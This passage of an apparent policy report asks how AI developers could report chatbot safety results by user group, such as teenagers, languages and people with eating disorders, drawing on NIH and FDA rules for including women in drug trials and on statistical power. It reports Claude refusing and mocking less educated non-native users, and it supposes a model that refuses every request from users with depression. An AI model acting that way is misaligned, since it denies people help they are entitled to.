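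Speakers of Hindi and Urdu can understand each other in everyday speech, so even a single figure for South Asian languages would hide a difference, as the single score for Slovenian does. The overall finding fits Gaikwad's small test, in which an open model gave more unsafe answers in languages other than English, but it suggests that stronger models need not have this problem.

Translated questions can't show what Urdu speakers would ask or how they would phrase it. A low score may also be due to a grader that reads Urdu poorly, which is a reason to have native speakers check some of the grades as well as the translations.

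In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions preceded by short user bios. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the bio described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On science questions, GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not significant. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same for people from the United States, Iran and China, but Claude did significantly worse for Iranians.

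Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no bio. The other two models refused such users no more often than anyone else. About 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking.

People often cite this experiment first, but it measured accuracy on old models, and a wrong answer in a science quiz is rarely dangerous. The refusals are more worrying, because the models refused questions on subjects such as drugs and women's health. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their bios were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. Refusal may also be less of a problem now. The models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 almost never refused, even on much riskier questions, although none was a Claude model.

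### Names, dialects and past conversations

Chatbots often store a user's first name, so a developer can replay a real request and change only the name. OpenAI did this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). It reran the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations on six of its own models, using names typical of men or women and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. An AI grader then compared the replies.

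Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference by gender or race in the quality of replies, such as accuracy or clarity. They found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies to random English requests. Requests to write a story produced the most, with a rate above 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. They also compared four models with versions from before the last stage of training, and the finished models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less bias.

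Only a developer could have run this experiment on such a scale, because only a developer has the conversations. OpenAI has continued the test, and its GPT-5.6 system card lists a first-person fairness evaluation. The evaluation is in a chapter on bias, so an auditor who read only the safety chapters would miss it.

The 2024 results are limited evidence about safety, though, because Eloundou and colleagues looked for poor quality and stereotypes, not dangerous advice. A name is also a weak signal of who someone is, and later work shows how much that matters.

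*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law. The paper used only questions whose right answer does not depend on race or sex. The prompts signalled the user's race through a first name, African American English, a real person's earlier chatbot conversations, or a plain statement.

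When names or earlier conversations signalled race, there was little or no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and plain statements often produced a difference, but not always in the same direction. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, Black users appeared to get higher or more favourable answers with at least one signal and lower or less favourable answers with another. Signals of sex also conflicted in eight of the nine. An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about 32% of the time for race and 23% for sex.

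Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement of race, between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time from a name, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. So when a name test finds no difference, the model may be treating the groups equally, or it may have failed to identify the user's group. OpenAI's null results could have either explanation.

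A user's dialect can also change a model's answers even if the model doesn't link the dialect to a group. OLMo 2, one of the small models, never identified users writing in African American English as Black, yet its answers to them differed from its usual answers by more than any other model's did.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports a similar problem with six kinds of signal. It finds the strongest bias with the most explicit signals, which may also be the least natural. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and publishing the result for each, because a pooled average would hide the differences between them. Their experiment restricted replies to yes, no or a number, so it can't show whether a fuller answer would have included a useful warning.

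### Real people and people playing a part

A study with real participants would recruit people from each group, let them ask their own questions, and have experts grade the conversations. It could show how people phrase a problem, whether they notice a bad answer, and whether they act on it. Such a study is slow and expensive, and some versions would be unethical, such as giving Aisha a calorie target to see whether she relapses. Different groups would also ask different questions, so a difference in harm might come from the questions rather than the model.

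Researchers have instead used samples of real behaviour, such as forum posts, saved conversations and recordings of children. Wang and colleagues call for studies with human participants, supervised by an ethics board, as the next step.

Testers can also pose as members of a group, which is how the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT for Teens was not alerting parents. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. Later conversations about suicide, self-harm or hiding an eating disorder lasted up to an hour.

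Role-play of this kind tests the whole product over a long conversation, which a list of single questions can't do, and it puts no child at risk. It doesn't measure how often real teenagers run into the same failure. To find out whether teenagers are worse off than adults, testers would also have to repeat the conversations on adult accounts.

Using an AI model to play the user is cheaper. When Arif and colleagues had an AI model play the child in simulated conversations, quality fell by as much as 0.96 points on the five-point scale, which suggests that single-question tests overstate the models' quality. But when Wang and colleagues piloted simulated users, the conversations drifted away from the original question, so the researchers went back to single questions.

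Simulated users can also introduce false differences between groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares survey answers from AI models playing different people with those from real respondents. The models roughly reproduced the real differences by job role and education, but added a small gender difference that the human data do not show. In a safety test, evaluators could mistake an error like this in the simulated users for a fault in the model being tested.

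### Records of ordinary use

Developers have records of what people ask their models. OpenAI uses such records, with identifying details removed, in its GPT-5.5 system card to estimate how often the model produces disallowed content on a sample that resembles normal traffic. This is the best way to learn how common a failure is, because the other methods mostly use requests that a tester chose.

Removing users' identities can also remove the information about which group they belong to. A developer could keep broad labels it already has, such as the language of the conversation or the age band the product has assigned. It usually has no label for disability or mental illness, and guessing either from private conversations would be intrusive.

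Logs also reflect both how the model behaves and what users ask. If teenagers ask about self-harm more often than adults do, they may get more unsafe replies even if the model answers the same request the same way for both groups. Those replies are still harmful and belong in the figures. But to find out why the rates differ, a developer would have to replay the same requests while changing what the model is told about the user, as Eloundou and colleagues did with names.

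Outsiders have no access to logs, but they can collect published reports of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classifies 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children by the type of harm and the failure behind it. These reports can reveal problems that testers never thought of, including harm to children who never used the product. But nobody knows how many conversations the incidents came from, or how many other incidents went unreported, so researchers can't use the reports to calculate a rate of harm or compare children with adults.

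### Invented profiles and automatic graders

In the main experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, the model never saw the user's profile. The result requires only that people like Aisha exist and sometimes ask how to lose weight, which they surely do. It is reasonable to doubt results that depend on the model seeing a profile, because people rarely open a conversation by listing their race, sex and BMI.

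The objection applies more strongly to Wang and colleagues, because they measured how models reacted to the bios. They based the bios on real social media profiles, which weakens the objection. But some of the forum posts mention the writer's own height or weight, so a model could have received a post and a bio that described different bodies.

Graders are the more likely source of error. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 out of 1 on hateful content, which OpenAI found reflected requests to translate text containing disallowed material. OpenAI's policies allow such translations. A grader that wrongly failed them would make the model look less safe than it is for any group that asks for many translations, such as recent immigrants.

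Grading errors do limited damage to a comparison between groups if they affect all groups equally, but they can create a gap or hide one if they affect one group more. A single figure for the grader's overall accuracy, like the 92 matches out of 100 that In and colleagues report, doesn't show whether errors are more common in one group, so experts need to check some replies from every group.

Eloundou and colleagues had human raters, balanced by gender or race, judge the same replies as an AI grader. The raters and the grader agreed closely on gender stereotypes but less well on racial ones, so the study's reassuring results on race deserve less confidence than those on gender.

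### When different answers are appropriate

A developer whose model answers two groups differently may say the difference is intentional, and sometimes that is a good defence. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child safety, cites evidence that some content harms minors even when it does not harm adults. A model that gave both groups the same answers would then fail to protect the minors.

The defence doesn't work for other questions. A person's race has no bearing on the salary or legal questions that Tonneau and colleagues used, so a consistent difference in the answers is hard to excuse. Some cases are more debatable, such as recommending an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, which Eloundou and colleagues counted as a racial stereotype. A safety report should not count that recommendation as dangerous, though it may be annoying.

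A practical method is to grade each reply by whether it is safe for the person who receives it, then compare how often the model fails each group. A simpler answer for a nine-year-old and a detailed one for an adult would both pass. The standard diet plan would fail for Aisha, even though everyone else got the same one.

Even with that comparison, a developer could make its model look safe for users with depression by having it refuse all their questions, including harmless ones. Its unsafe-response rate for the group would be zero, but those users would lose a useful product. Developers should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests from the same group. In and colleagues measured helpfulness, but with general profiles such as a healthy man with no criminal record. A model that refused every request from ill users and answered every request from healthy ones could score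 perfectly on both health-related safety and helpfulness.

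## Choosing the user groups and hazards to cover

No developer can run every safety test for every kind of user, so a rule has to specify which groups and hazards it covers. The 1993 Act named women and members of minority groups. People who defend requiring separate results for women often cite a few drugs that seemed to work differently in women or to harm them more. Some of these examples are weaker evidence than is commonly thought, but there is a better reason to report results separately.

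### What the drug cases show

Aspirin reduced heart attacks by 44% in the trial of male physicians that Nadel described to Congress. In the later trial of women, *A randomized trial of low-dose aspirin* (2005), those taking aspirin had 17% fewer strokes over ten years than those on a placebo, but about as many heart attacks.

Later evidence doesn't support the neat contrast these results suggested, with aspirin preventing heart attacks in men and strokes in women. *Aspirin use to prevent cardiovascular disease and colorectal cancer* (2022), a review for the US government research agency AHRQ, pooled 11 trials with 134,470 participants and found no compelling evidence that aspirin's relative benefit or bleeding risk differs by sex. In *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendations are independent of the US government, uses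 age and the risk of heart disease to advise who should start taking aspirin. The original contrast came from two trials that used different doses in different decades. Age may also explain part of it, since men tend to develop heart disease earlier, and aspirin did reduce heart attacks among the women aged 65 and over.

Doctors could find this out only because later trials enrolled both sexes. A result that shows no difference between the sexes is also useful to women, because it lets them rely on evidence from men.

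Withdrawn drugs give more direct evidence of harm. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2001) concludes that eight of the ten prescription drugs withdrawn in the United States from 1997 to 2000 posed greater health risks for women than for men. For four of the eight, the reason may be that more women took them. Women had most of the reported cases of heart valve disease from the appetite suppressants Pondimin and Redux, but they were also most of the users. Women accounted for over two-thirds of deaths from liver failure among people taking Rezulin, a diabetes drug, but doctors also prescribed it to women more often. The FDA had approved the fourth, Lotronex, only for women.

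Men and women both widely used the other four drugs. Seldane, Hismanal and Propulsid could cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Women ran a higher risk of it, probably because the interval between their heart contractions is naturally longer and because male hormones make the heart less sensitive to these drugs. Posicor slowed the heart, especially in elderly women.

So the well-known "eight out of ten" includes only four drugs that clearly put women at greater risk than men taking the same drug. GAO also warned that withdrawals give an incomplete picture of drug safety, because they depend partly on what alternatives are available. Rezulin, for example, stayed on sale until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. Withdrawals have since become rarer. *Food and Drug Administration Beyond the 2001 Government Accountability Office Report* (Jenkins, Munoz and colleagues, 2021) counted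 19 for safety reasons in the following 17 years.

Heavy use is still a good reason to look at a group. If most of a chatbot's questions about extreme dieting come from teenagers, bad answers will mostly harm teenagers, even if adults get equally bad ones.

### The dispute over zolpidem

Zolpidem, a sleeping pill best known as Ambien, is the most disputed example. The FDA halved the recommended starting dose for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for the standard pill (*Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs*, 2013). Eight hours after a 10 mg dose, about 15% of women and 3% of men still had enough of the drug in their blood to make driving more dangerous. The FDA also wanted doctors to consider the lower dose for men, which many later accounts leave out.

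Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues (2023), in *Making a ‘sex-difference fact’*, trace the decision to a dispute over a different zolpidem product, Intermezzo, which people take when they wake during the night. The FDA had twice refused to approve it because of concerns about driving the next morning. The manufacturer then proposed half the dose for women, based on a new analysis of old data, and the FDA agreed. The FDA later extended the lower dose for women to Ambien. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference between the sexes shrinks greatly after adjusting for body weight, and that women taking zolpidem don't have more adverse events than men.

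In *Zolpidem and Gender*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2019) also reject the lower dose, but their findings on weight are different. Women in their data cleared the drug 35% more slowly than men, and weight did not explain the gap. Even so, road tests showed no impairment in either sex eight hours after a 10 mg dose. Greenblatt and colleagues worry that the lower dose leaves some women with untreated insomnia. Canada adopted separate doses, but the European regulator considered the evidence insufficient.

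For AI, the disagreement about weight matters less than the critics' shared objection that the FDA acted on a difference in blood levels rather than on evidence of a difference in harm. AI testers could make the same mistake by treating a difference in the tone or length of answers as a difference in safety. A gap between groups also doesn't always call for separate treatment. The FDA said that 5 mg of zolpidem works for many men too, so a lower starting dose for everyone was a reasonable option. Similarly, a chatbot could put the warning about eating disorders at the top of every diet plan, without trying to work out which users have a disorder.

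Other differences between the sexes may be real but hard to interpret. *Outcome differences by sex in oncology clinical trials* (Kammula, Schäffer and colleagues, 2024) identified 288 cancer trials that had compared survival or response to treatment by sex. Women did significantly better in 42% of them and men in 16%. But women may live longer with some cancers whichever drug they take, and researchers are more likely to publicize a difference than its absence. The team also checked 75 large trials that had seemed to lack a comparison by sex. Eight had one in the supplementary material, and seven of those showed no significant difference.

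### NIH's three-way rule

If a legislature waited for proof of a difference before requiring tests, many groups would go untested. NIH avoids this by making researchers' duties depend on what earlier studies show. NIH's *Revision* (2025), the current version of its policy, applies this approach to phase III trials, the large late-stage trials that compare a treatment with a standard treatment or a control. Researchers first review existing evidence, which can include animal experiments and observations of patients. The table shows what they must then do, with an equivalent for AI.

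| Earlier evidence | NIH's requirement | Equivalent for an AI safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly supports an important difference | Design the trial to answer the main question for each group, with enough participants in each | Run enough cases to give each group a reliable result of its own |
| Strongly counts against one | No requirement to select participants by group, though NIH encourages including and analysing them | Report one overall result |
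| Leaves the question open | Include enough people from each group for a valid analysis, an unbiased comparison that may be too small to settle the question | Run some cases for each group and publish the comparison, with its uncertainty |

The third row is the most useful for AI because it makes a lack of evidence a reason to collect some. Before 1993, researchers who knew nothing about a drug's effects in women could keep studying men.

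NIH considers a difference important if it matters for patients or public health, whether or not it is statistically significant. Even a trivial difference can be statistically significant with enough data, and a large one can fail to reach significance in a small study.

Researchers can leave a group out if including it would be inappropriate for the participants' health or the purpose of the research, and NIH's director can allow other exceptions. Researchers cannot leave women out of a clinical trial to save money. AI developers would have less reason to object to a similar rule, since adding simulated teenagers to a test costs much less than recruiting patients.

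### A procedure for AI developers

For each hazard and group, a developer could follow four steps:

1. Ask whom a bad answer would hurt. If it would hurt the user, continue. If it would hurt other people, report one overall result, unless something about the user or the request makes the safeguard less likely to work.
2. Look for evidence that the harm differs between groups. This could come from tests of earlier models, reported incidents, or what doctors and teachers know about the group.
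3. Use the matching row of the table to decide how much testing to do.
4. Publish the reasons, and review the decision for each new main model.

The review matters because a chatbot changes every few months, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same. Until it has tested a new model, a developer should assume that any known gap remains. It should also repeat tests that found no gap, because an update can create one. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers got worse after OpenAI launched the version designed for them.

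At NIH, outside scientists review the applicant's plan. An AI developer that judged the evidence without outside review would be tempted to choose the second row, which requires the least work. A rule could prevent this by starting every pairing of a group with a user-borne hazard in the third row and letting a developer move it to the second only with published evidence.

### Self-harm and weapons

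The first step is easy because a bad reply about self-harm can hurt the teenager who receives it. The evidence for a difference between teenagers and adults is less direct. OpenAI reports scores for under-18s but no comparable score for adults, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers posed as teenagers. But OpenAI already sets stricter limits for minors, which makes sense only if some answers are riskier for them, and that is probably enough to justify the first row.

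The developer would then measure how often the model gives unsafe replies to minors and to adults, using enough cases from each group. The developer would report separately on minors whom the product misclassifies as adults. Some results, such as whether the product alerts a parent, would have no adult equivalent, and the developer could report those for teenagers alone.

If the developer disputed the evidence, the third row would apply. The developer would still have to test both groups and publish the comparison, but with fewer test cases.

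Help with weapons is different, because the likely victims are people other than the user. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous to the public whether a man or a woman asked for them. Separate results by sex or ethnicity would not show that the model was safer for any group, and they might encourage a developer to treat users from some ethnic groups with more suspicion.

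A developer should test even its weapons safeguards in many languages, because an attacker can translate a request in seconds and Gaikwad's small experiment suggests that safeguards can fail more often outside English. The results would measure how well the safeguards work in each language, not how safe its speakers are. Publishing the details could show attackers which language to use, so the developer might give those details only to a regulator.

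Developers should also test harmless requests separately and compare refusal rates by user group. A safeguard meant to protect other people can hurt the user. For example, a chemistry student with an Arabic name might be refused more often than one with an English name who asks the same homework question.

### Sorting the hazards

The table applies the first step to other common hazards.

| Hazard | Who usually bears the harm | Separate results by user group? |
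|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and disordered eating | The user | Yes, especially by age and mental health |
| Bad advice on health, money or law | The user | Yes |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | The user | Yes, especially by age and mental health |
| Help with fraud | The person the user deceives | No, but results by type of victim may be useful |
| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Other people | Not for sex, age or ethnicity; test the language of the request |
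| Loss of control over an AI system | Potentially everyone | No |

A model that readily writes scam letters aimed at pensioners endangers older people, even though most of them will never have used it. A developer could test whether the model refuses to write these letters as often as it refuses to write scams aimed at younger adults, and report the results by type of victim.

The category some hazards belong to depends on the product. If an AI agent with access to a user's computer installs malicious software by mistake, the user is the victim of a cybersecurity failure. Users with little technical knowledge may be less likely to notice, so separate results for such users could make sense.

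Sorting hazards this way leaves out much of what developers' published safety frameworks cover, because those frameworks focus on catastrophic risks. A rule on user groups would therefore have to supplement tests for weapons and loss of control rather than replace them.

### Which groups to name

The case for requiring separate results is strongest for age. What is safe for children and teenagers differs from what is safe for adults, and some developers already give these younger users a different product. There is much less evidence about older users, so tests for them belong in the third row of the table.

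Language is the easiest group to test, and the rule should require developers to say which dialects they covered.

Mental health matters for fewer hazards, but the harm from them can be severe. A category such as "users with a mental illness" would be too broad, because the standard diet plan that endangers Aisha, the invented 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, may be harmless to someone with a fear of flying. The rule should name conditions for each hazard, such as eating disorders for questions about diet and exercise.

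The same approach should apply to disability. A blind user who asks a model to read a medicine label can't check the answer against the label, so an error that a sighted user would catch could lead to the wrong dose. People with an intellectual disability may find it harder to spot bad advice about money. These risks are plausible but have little published evidence, so they fall under the third row.

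Sex was the original category in medicine, but it probably shouldn't have the same priority for AI. Experiments so far have mostly found small or inconsistent differences between men and women. Health advice is the clearest exception, because the right answer can depend on the user's sex. A woman in the United States who asks for the usual starting dose of Ambien should be told 5 mg, regardless of one's view of the evidence for that figure.

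Ethnicity is the hardest to define. NIH uses the US government's categories, describes them as "social-political constructs", and relies on people to report their own subgroup. Its list of minority groups includes Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African. These work for comparing American studies, but each country would need its own categories. "Asian", for example, covers more than half of the world's population, so a developer could learn little from it about users in India or Indonesia.

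Testing for ethnic differences is still worthwhile because it can catch discrimination, for example in legal or financial advice. The developer should use several signals of ethnicity, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend.

A broad group can also be a poor substitute for the cause of the harm. If body weight were the reason some people had too much zolpidem in their blood, it would be better for a doctor to ask about weight than sex. In the eating disorder experiment by Wang and colleagues, body size affected the safety of replies much more than sex or race did. A developer that finds a gap between two groups should look for a more specific cause before deciding how to fix it.

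### Combinations and small groups

Results reported for one trait at a time can fail to show a problem in a combination of traits. In studies of a low-dose, slow-release form of zolpidem, the FDA found that about 15% of adult women and 5% of adult men still had a high level of the drug in their blood after eight hours. Among elderly people, the figure was about 10% for both sexes. A comparison by sex alone would not have shown that the gap between women and men differed by age.

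Testing every combination of user traits is impractical. Three age bands, ten languages, two sexes, six ethnic groups, and a yes or no each for disability and mental illness make 1,440 combinations. At 100 conversations per combination, a developer would need 144,000 conversations for a single hazard, and experts could check only a small fraction of them.

A rule could instead require results for each trait and for a short list of combinations, each chosen for a specific reason. Teenagers with eating disorders are an obvious choice for questions about dieting. Teenagers who write in languages other than English are another obvious group to include, because a system that recognizes a worried 14-year-old in English may not do so in Bengali. The developer could add combinations when incident reports or an earlier test pointed to a problem.

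Small groups are easier to include in an AI test than in a medical trial. A hospital may struggle to find 50 patients with a rare condition, but a tester can write 50 questions from simulated users with that condition in a day. Making the questions realistic is harder. If the tester has never met anyone with the condition, the questions may all repeat the same stereotype, so people who have it should help write them.

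### When the developer doesn't know who the user is

People who join a medical trial expect researchers to ask about their age, sex and health, but chatbot users may give only an email address. A rule requiring results for users with depression could lead a developer to compile a list of them, which a hacker could steal or the company could misuse.

A company can try to infer a trait, as OpenAI does with age. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account probably belonged to someone under 18. The signals include the time of day a person uses the product, the age of the account and the age the person gave, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed users it identifies as minors in ChatGPT for Teens, according to Constantin's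 *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The estimate can change, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that someone who has used the adult version may later be moved to the teen one. Adults placed there by mistake can get this corrected by verifying their age, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* points out that this may mean giving an outside company an official ID or a selfie video.

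Complaints are a poor way to measure these errors. OpenAI would hear much more from adults stuck in the teen version than from 15-year-olds with the adult version, who may be happy to have it, yet the second error is more dangerous. To measure both, OpenAI would need to test the system on people whose ages it already knew.

Age prediction has a purpose beyond reporting, since it determines which protections a user gets. A system that guessed users' ethnicity or mental illness only to report results by group would be much harder to justify.

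Asking users directly is more respectful, and it works well for information people don't mind sharing, such as their preferred language. It works badly for age, because a teenager who wants the adult version can enter a false birthday. Many people would also refuse to tell a technology company about a psychiatric diagnosis, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

Test profiles avoid most of this because the user is invented. The testers who posed as teenagers for the Youth AI Safety Institute didn't need any information about real ChatGPT users. A developer can also give every group the same questions and run the test before release. Profiles can't show how many real users have a trait or how often they encounter a failure, but a developer doesn't need those figures to comply with a rule that requires a comparison between groups.

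Volunteer panels can show whether the profiles are realistic. An independent organisation could recruit people with different disabilities, languages and health conditions, ask them to write questions in their own words, and give the developer the questions without the names. Children could also help to check age prediction, if their parents agreed. The panels would be small, and their members might be more confident or better informed than others in their group. NIH's exception for participants' health would apply here, since nobody should ask a person recovering from anorexia to try out diet advice from an untested model.

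A sensible rule would require developers to use test profiles for every named group and to check the most serious hazards with a volunteer panel. Developers could use age bands and language settings they already hold for other reasons, but the rule should forbid them from collecting or inferring any other trait from ordinary users just to comply.

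## Setting sample sizes and analysing differences

A developer that tests its model on 20 simulated teenagers and 20 simulated adults can report a result for each group, but the results would show almost nothing about whether the model is less safe for teenagers. A rule on user groups therefore has to address how many test cases are enough. NIH faced a similar question in 1993, when Congress told it to ensure that trials could show whether a treatment affects women differently. Read strictly, the new law could have made trials several times larger.

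### The argument over "valid analysis"

The Act requires NIH to ensure that a trial's design is "sufficient to provide for valid analysis" of such differences, but it doesn't define "valid analysis". A strict reader could take "sufficient" to mean that every trial needs high statistical power, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. The Act made this reading plausible by banning the exclusion of women to save money and by requiring "substantial scientific data" before researchers could claim that the sexes respond alike.

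Two statisticians, Steven Piantadosi and Janet Wittes, attacked the provision in a 1993 journal article, "Politically Correct Clinical Trials". They were concerned that trials large enough to satisfy a strict reading of it would be impractical. Piantadosi later argued that if a disease occurs in both sexes, its causes probably don't depend on sex, so there is little reason to expect the treatment's effect to. This argument is more convincing for a drug's benefits than for its side effects. Seldane, for example, treated hay fever in both sexes but was riskier for women.

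The Institute of Medicine's *Women and Health Research* (1994) took a position between Congress and the critics. Its committee wanted trials to include both sexes wherever possible, and it rejected the idea that adding women makes it harder to see whether a treatment works overall. Unless researchers expect the sexes to respond differently, a year of follow-up on a woman gives as much information as a year on a man. But the committee believed the Act required every trial to enrol enough women and men for separate analyses, and it called this "neither good policy nor good science". It expected researchers to spend a lot of money looking for implausible differences and to find some by chance.

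The committee wanted trials to have enough power to detect a sex difference only where a review of the evidence justified it. But where there was no information either way, it recommended that researchers include enough of both sexes to detect differences "when feasible". For many treatments, nobody had looked for sex differences, so this exception could have brought back much of the expense.

NIH (1994) defines a valid analysis as an unbiased one, meaning that it would give the correct difference on average if researchers could repeat the study many times. It does not need high statistical power, and even a small study can and should include one. NIH still uses this definition. It asks researchers to assign people of each sex and ethnic group to treatments by an unbiased process such as randomisation, to judge the outcomes without bias, and to compare the treatment's effects between groups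 with sound statistical methods. NIH requires more than this only where earlier studies strongly suggest a difference.

Freedman, Simon and colleagues (1995), in *Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical trials*, gave the view of the people who ran NIH's trials. They argued against designing a trial to detect differences between groups without prior evidence of such differences, and thought that pooling several trials was the best way to find them. Berlin and Ellenberg (2009), in *Inclusion of women in clinical trials*, agree that giving every trial enough power to detect these differences would make trials infeasible, but point out that Freedman and colleagues did not make clear where the prior evidence would come from. NIH's definition partly answers this, because every small, unbiased comparison adds some evidence for the next trial.

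NIH's public description of the policy is easy to misread. *Clinical Research and Trials*, a page from its Office of Research on Women's Health, says that large trials include women "in numbers adequate to allow for valid analyses". Most readers would take that to mean that the trial can detect a difference if there is one. A rule for AI developers that used the phrase "valid analysis" without the definition would be easy to misread in the same way.

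### Why a difference takes so many patients

Suppose that 10% of patients with some disease die without a new drug and 8% die with it. The James Lind Library's *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials* describes the convention that a trial should have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. By that standard, a trial of this drug would need about 6,400 patients, half of them taking the drug.

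If the drug instead prevents three deaths per 100 men and one per 100 women, the average is still two, and the gap between the sexes is also two. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the treatment's effect depends on a trait of the patient. A trial with equal numbers of men and women would need about 25,700 patients to detect it, four times as many as before.

The fourfold increase has two causes. Each sex supplies only half the patients, so the estimate for each sex has twice the variance (a measure of random scatter) of the overall estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, which doubles the figure again. With N patients and a variance of σ² between individual outcomes, the variance is 4σ²/N for the overall effect, 8σ²/N for the effect in each sex and 16σ²/N for the gap between the sexes. Researchers therefore need four times as many patients to estimate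 the gap as precisely as the overall effect. If the gap is half as large as the overall effect, they need 16 times as many to have the same chance of detecting it.

A trial with 80% power to detect its main effect has only about 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size, so it will miss such an interaction about seven times in ten.

Unequal numbers make this worse. In 2000 GAO found NIH-funded trials on AIDS and sudden cardiac death that aimed for only 20 to 25% women, in line with how common the conditions were among women. NIH staff said earlier research gave no reason to expect a difference, and that the researchers would look at the data for each group anyway and notice anything that needed further study. But if women are 20% of the patients, a trial must be 6.25 times larger to detect an interaction as big as its main effect. At its normal size, its power to detect that interaction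 is about 20%, so the researchers would probably have missed such a difference.

NIH's compromise kept trials affordable, but it also meant that many produced unbiased results for women that were too imprecise to use. The Institute of Medicine's *Women's Health Research* (2010) points out that a study needs enough participants from a group, not just some, to evaluate effects in that group. Pooling can make imprecise results usable, but only if researchers publish them and the trials are similar enough to combine. Berlin and Ellenberg warn that the trials often differ too much.

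### Two separate results are not a comparison

Many researchers report a treatment's effect in men and women separately but avoid the hard calculation of whether the effects differ. Kammula and colleagues found this in 17 of the 75 large cancer trials they checked by hand. Fourteen of the 17 appeared in four leading journals, which print these results in a standard chart with a row for each sex.

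Readers can easily conclude from such a chart, wrongly, that a treatment works in one sex but not the other. Suppose a drug prevents three deaths per 100 men, with a margin of error of two, and two deaths per 100 women, with a margin of 2.5. The result is statistically significant for men, because the range of one to five excludes zero, but not for women, because the range of –0.5 to 4.5 includes it. The gap between the sexes is only one death per 100, with a margin of 3.2, so there is no good evidence that the drug's effect differs between them. Kammula and colleagues recommend adding a direct test of the interaction.

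An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting that its model passed a safety threshold for adults and narrowly failed it for teenagers. The developer should calculate the difference between the two groups' results and the margin of error for that difference.

### Differences that appear by chance

Testing many groups raises the risk of finding differences that don't exist. If a developer runs 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and none of the groups really differ, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

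The most famous demonstration of how misleading small groups can be comes from ISIS-2, a trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988. Aspirin clearly saved lives. But when the investigators divided the patients by star sign to illustrate the problem, aspirin appeared slightly harmful for people born under Gemini or Libra and strongly beneficial for everyone else. There are 66 possible pairs of star signs, so it isn't surprising that one pair looked bad.

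Thirty years after the article with Piantadosi, Wittes returned to the subject in a panel discussion, *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (Roes and Wittes, 2023). One example is a blood pressure trial of 4,736 older people in which treatment cut strokes by about 30%. In subgroups of more than 3,500 people, the results stayed close to that figure. In subgroups of under 1,000, they ranged from a dramatic benefit to considerable harm, and Wittes attributes this variation to noise.

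Researchers can spend a lot of money following up a subgroup difference that arose by chance. Wittes also describes an early trial of an ovarian cancer drug called oregovomab. Among high-risk patients, 79% of those on the drug were alive and free of the disease after six months, compared with 39% of those on a placebo. The drug had no effect overall, and lower-risk patients seemed to do worse on it. The researchers nevertheless ran a phase III trial in high-risk patients, which found no benefit.

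In 2016 Wallach and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that when researchers pooled trials, only eight of 109 comparisons (7%) showed a statistically significant sex difference in treatment effect. Chance alone would produce five or six. This is the best evidence that large sex differences are uncommon, but it can't show that they are rare. If a tenth of the comparisons had involved a real difference, and each of those had the 29% power of the drug trial above, about eight of the 109 would still have been significant.

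Low power also makes statistically significant results less trustworthy. Suppose a developer makes 100 comparisons, of which ten involve real gaps. With 80% power it would find about eight of them, along with four or five false alarms. With 20% power it would find about two and still have four or five false alarms, so most of the gaps it announced would be false.

The usual remedy is to plan a few comparisons in advance and label the rest as exploratory. Wittes quotes a colleague's warning that planning many comparisons is equivalent to planning none. Kit Roes, a statistician who also works on European drug approvals, thinks researchers should state beforehand which group they expect to do worse and why. In his experience, people can find a plausible explanation for any result afterwards, or for its opposite. Even a good explanation doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right. At the same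 meeting, Lisa McShane estimated that perhaps 20% or fewer of the early trials matching cancer drugs to particular mutations had succeeded, even though the biology seemed convincing.

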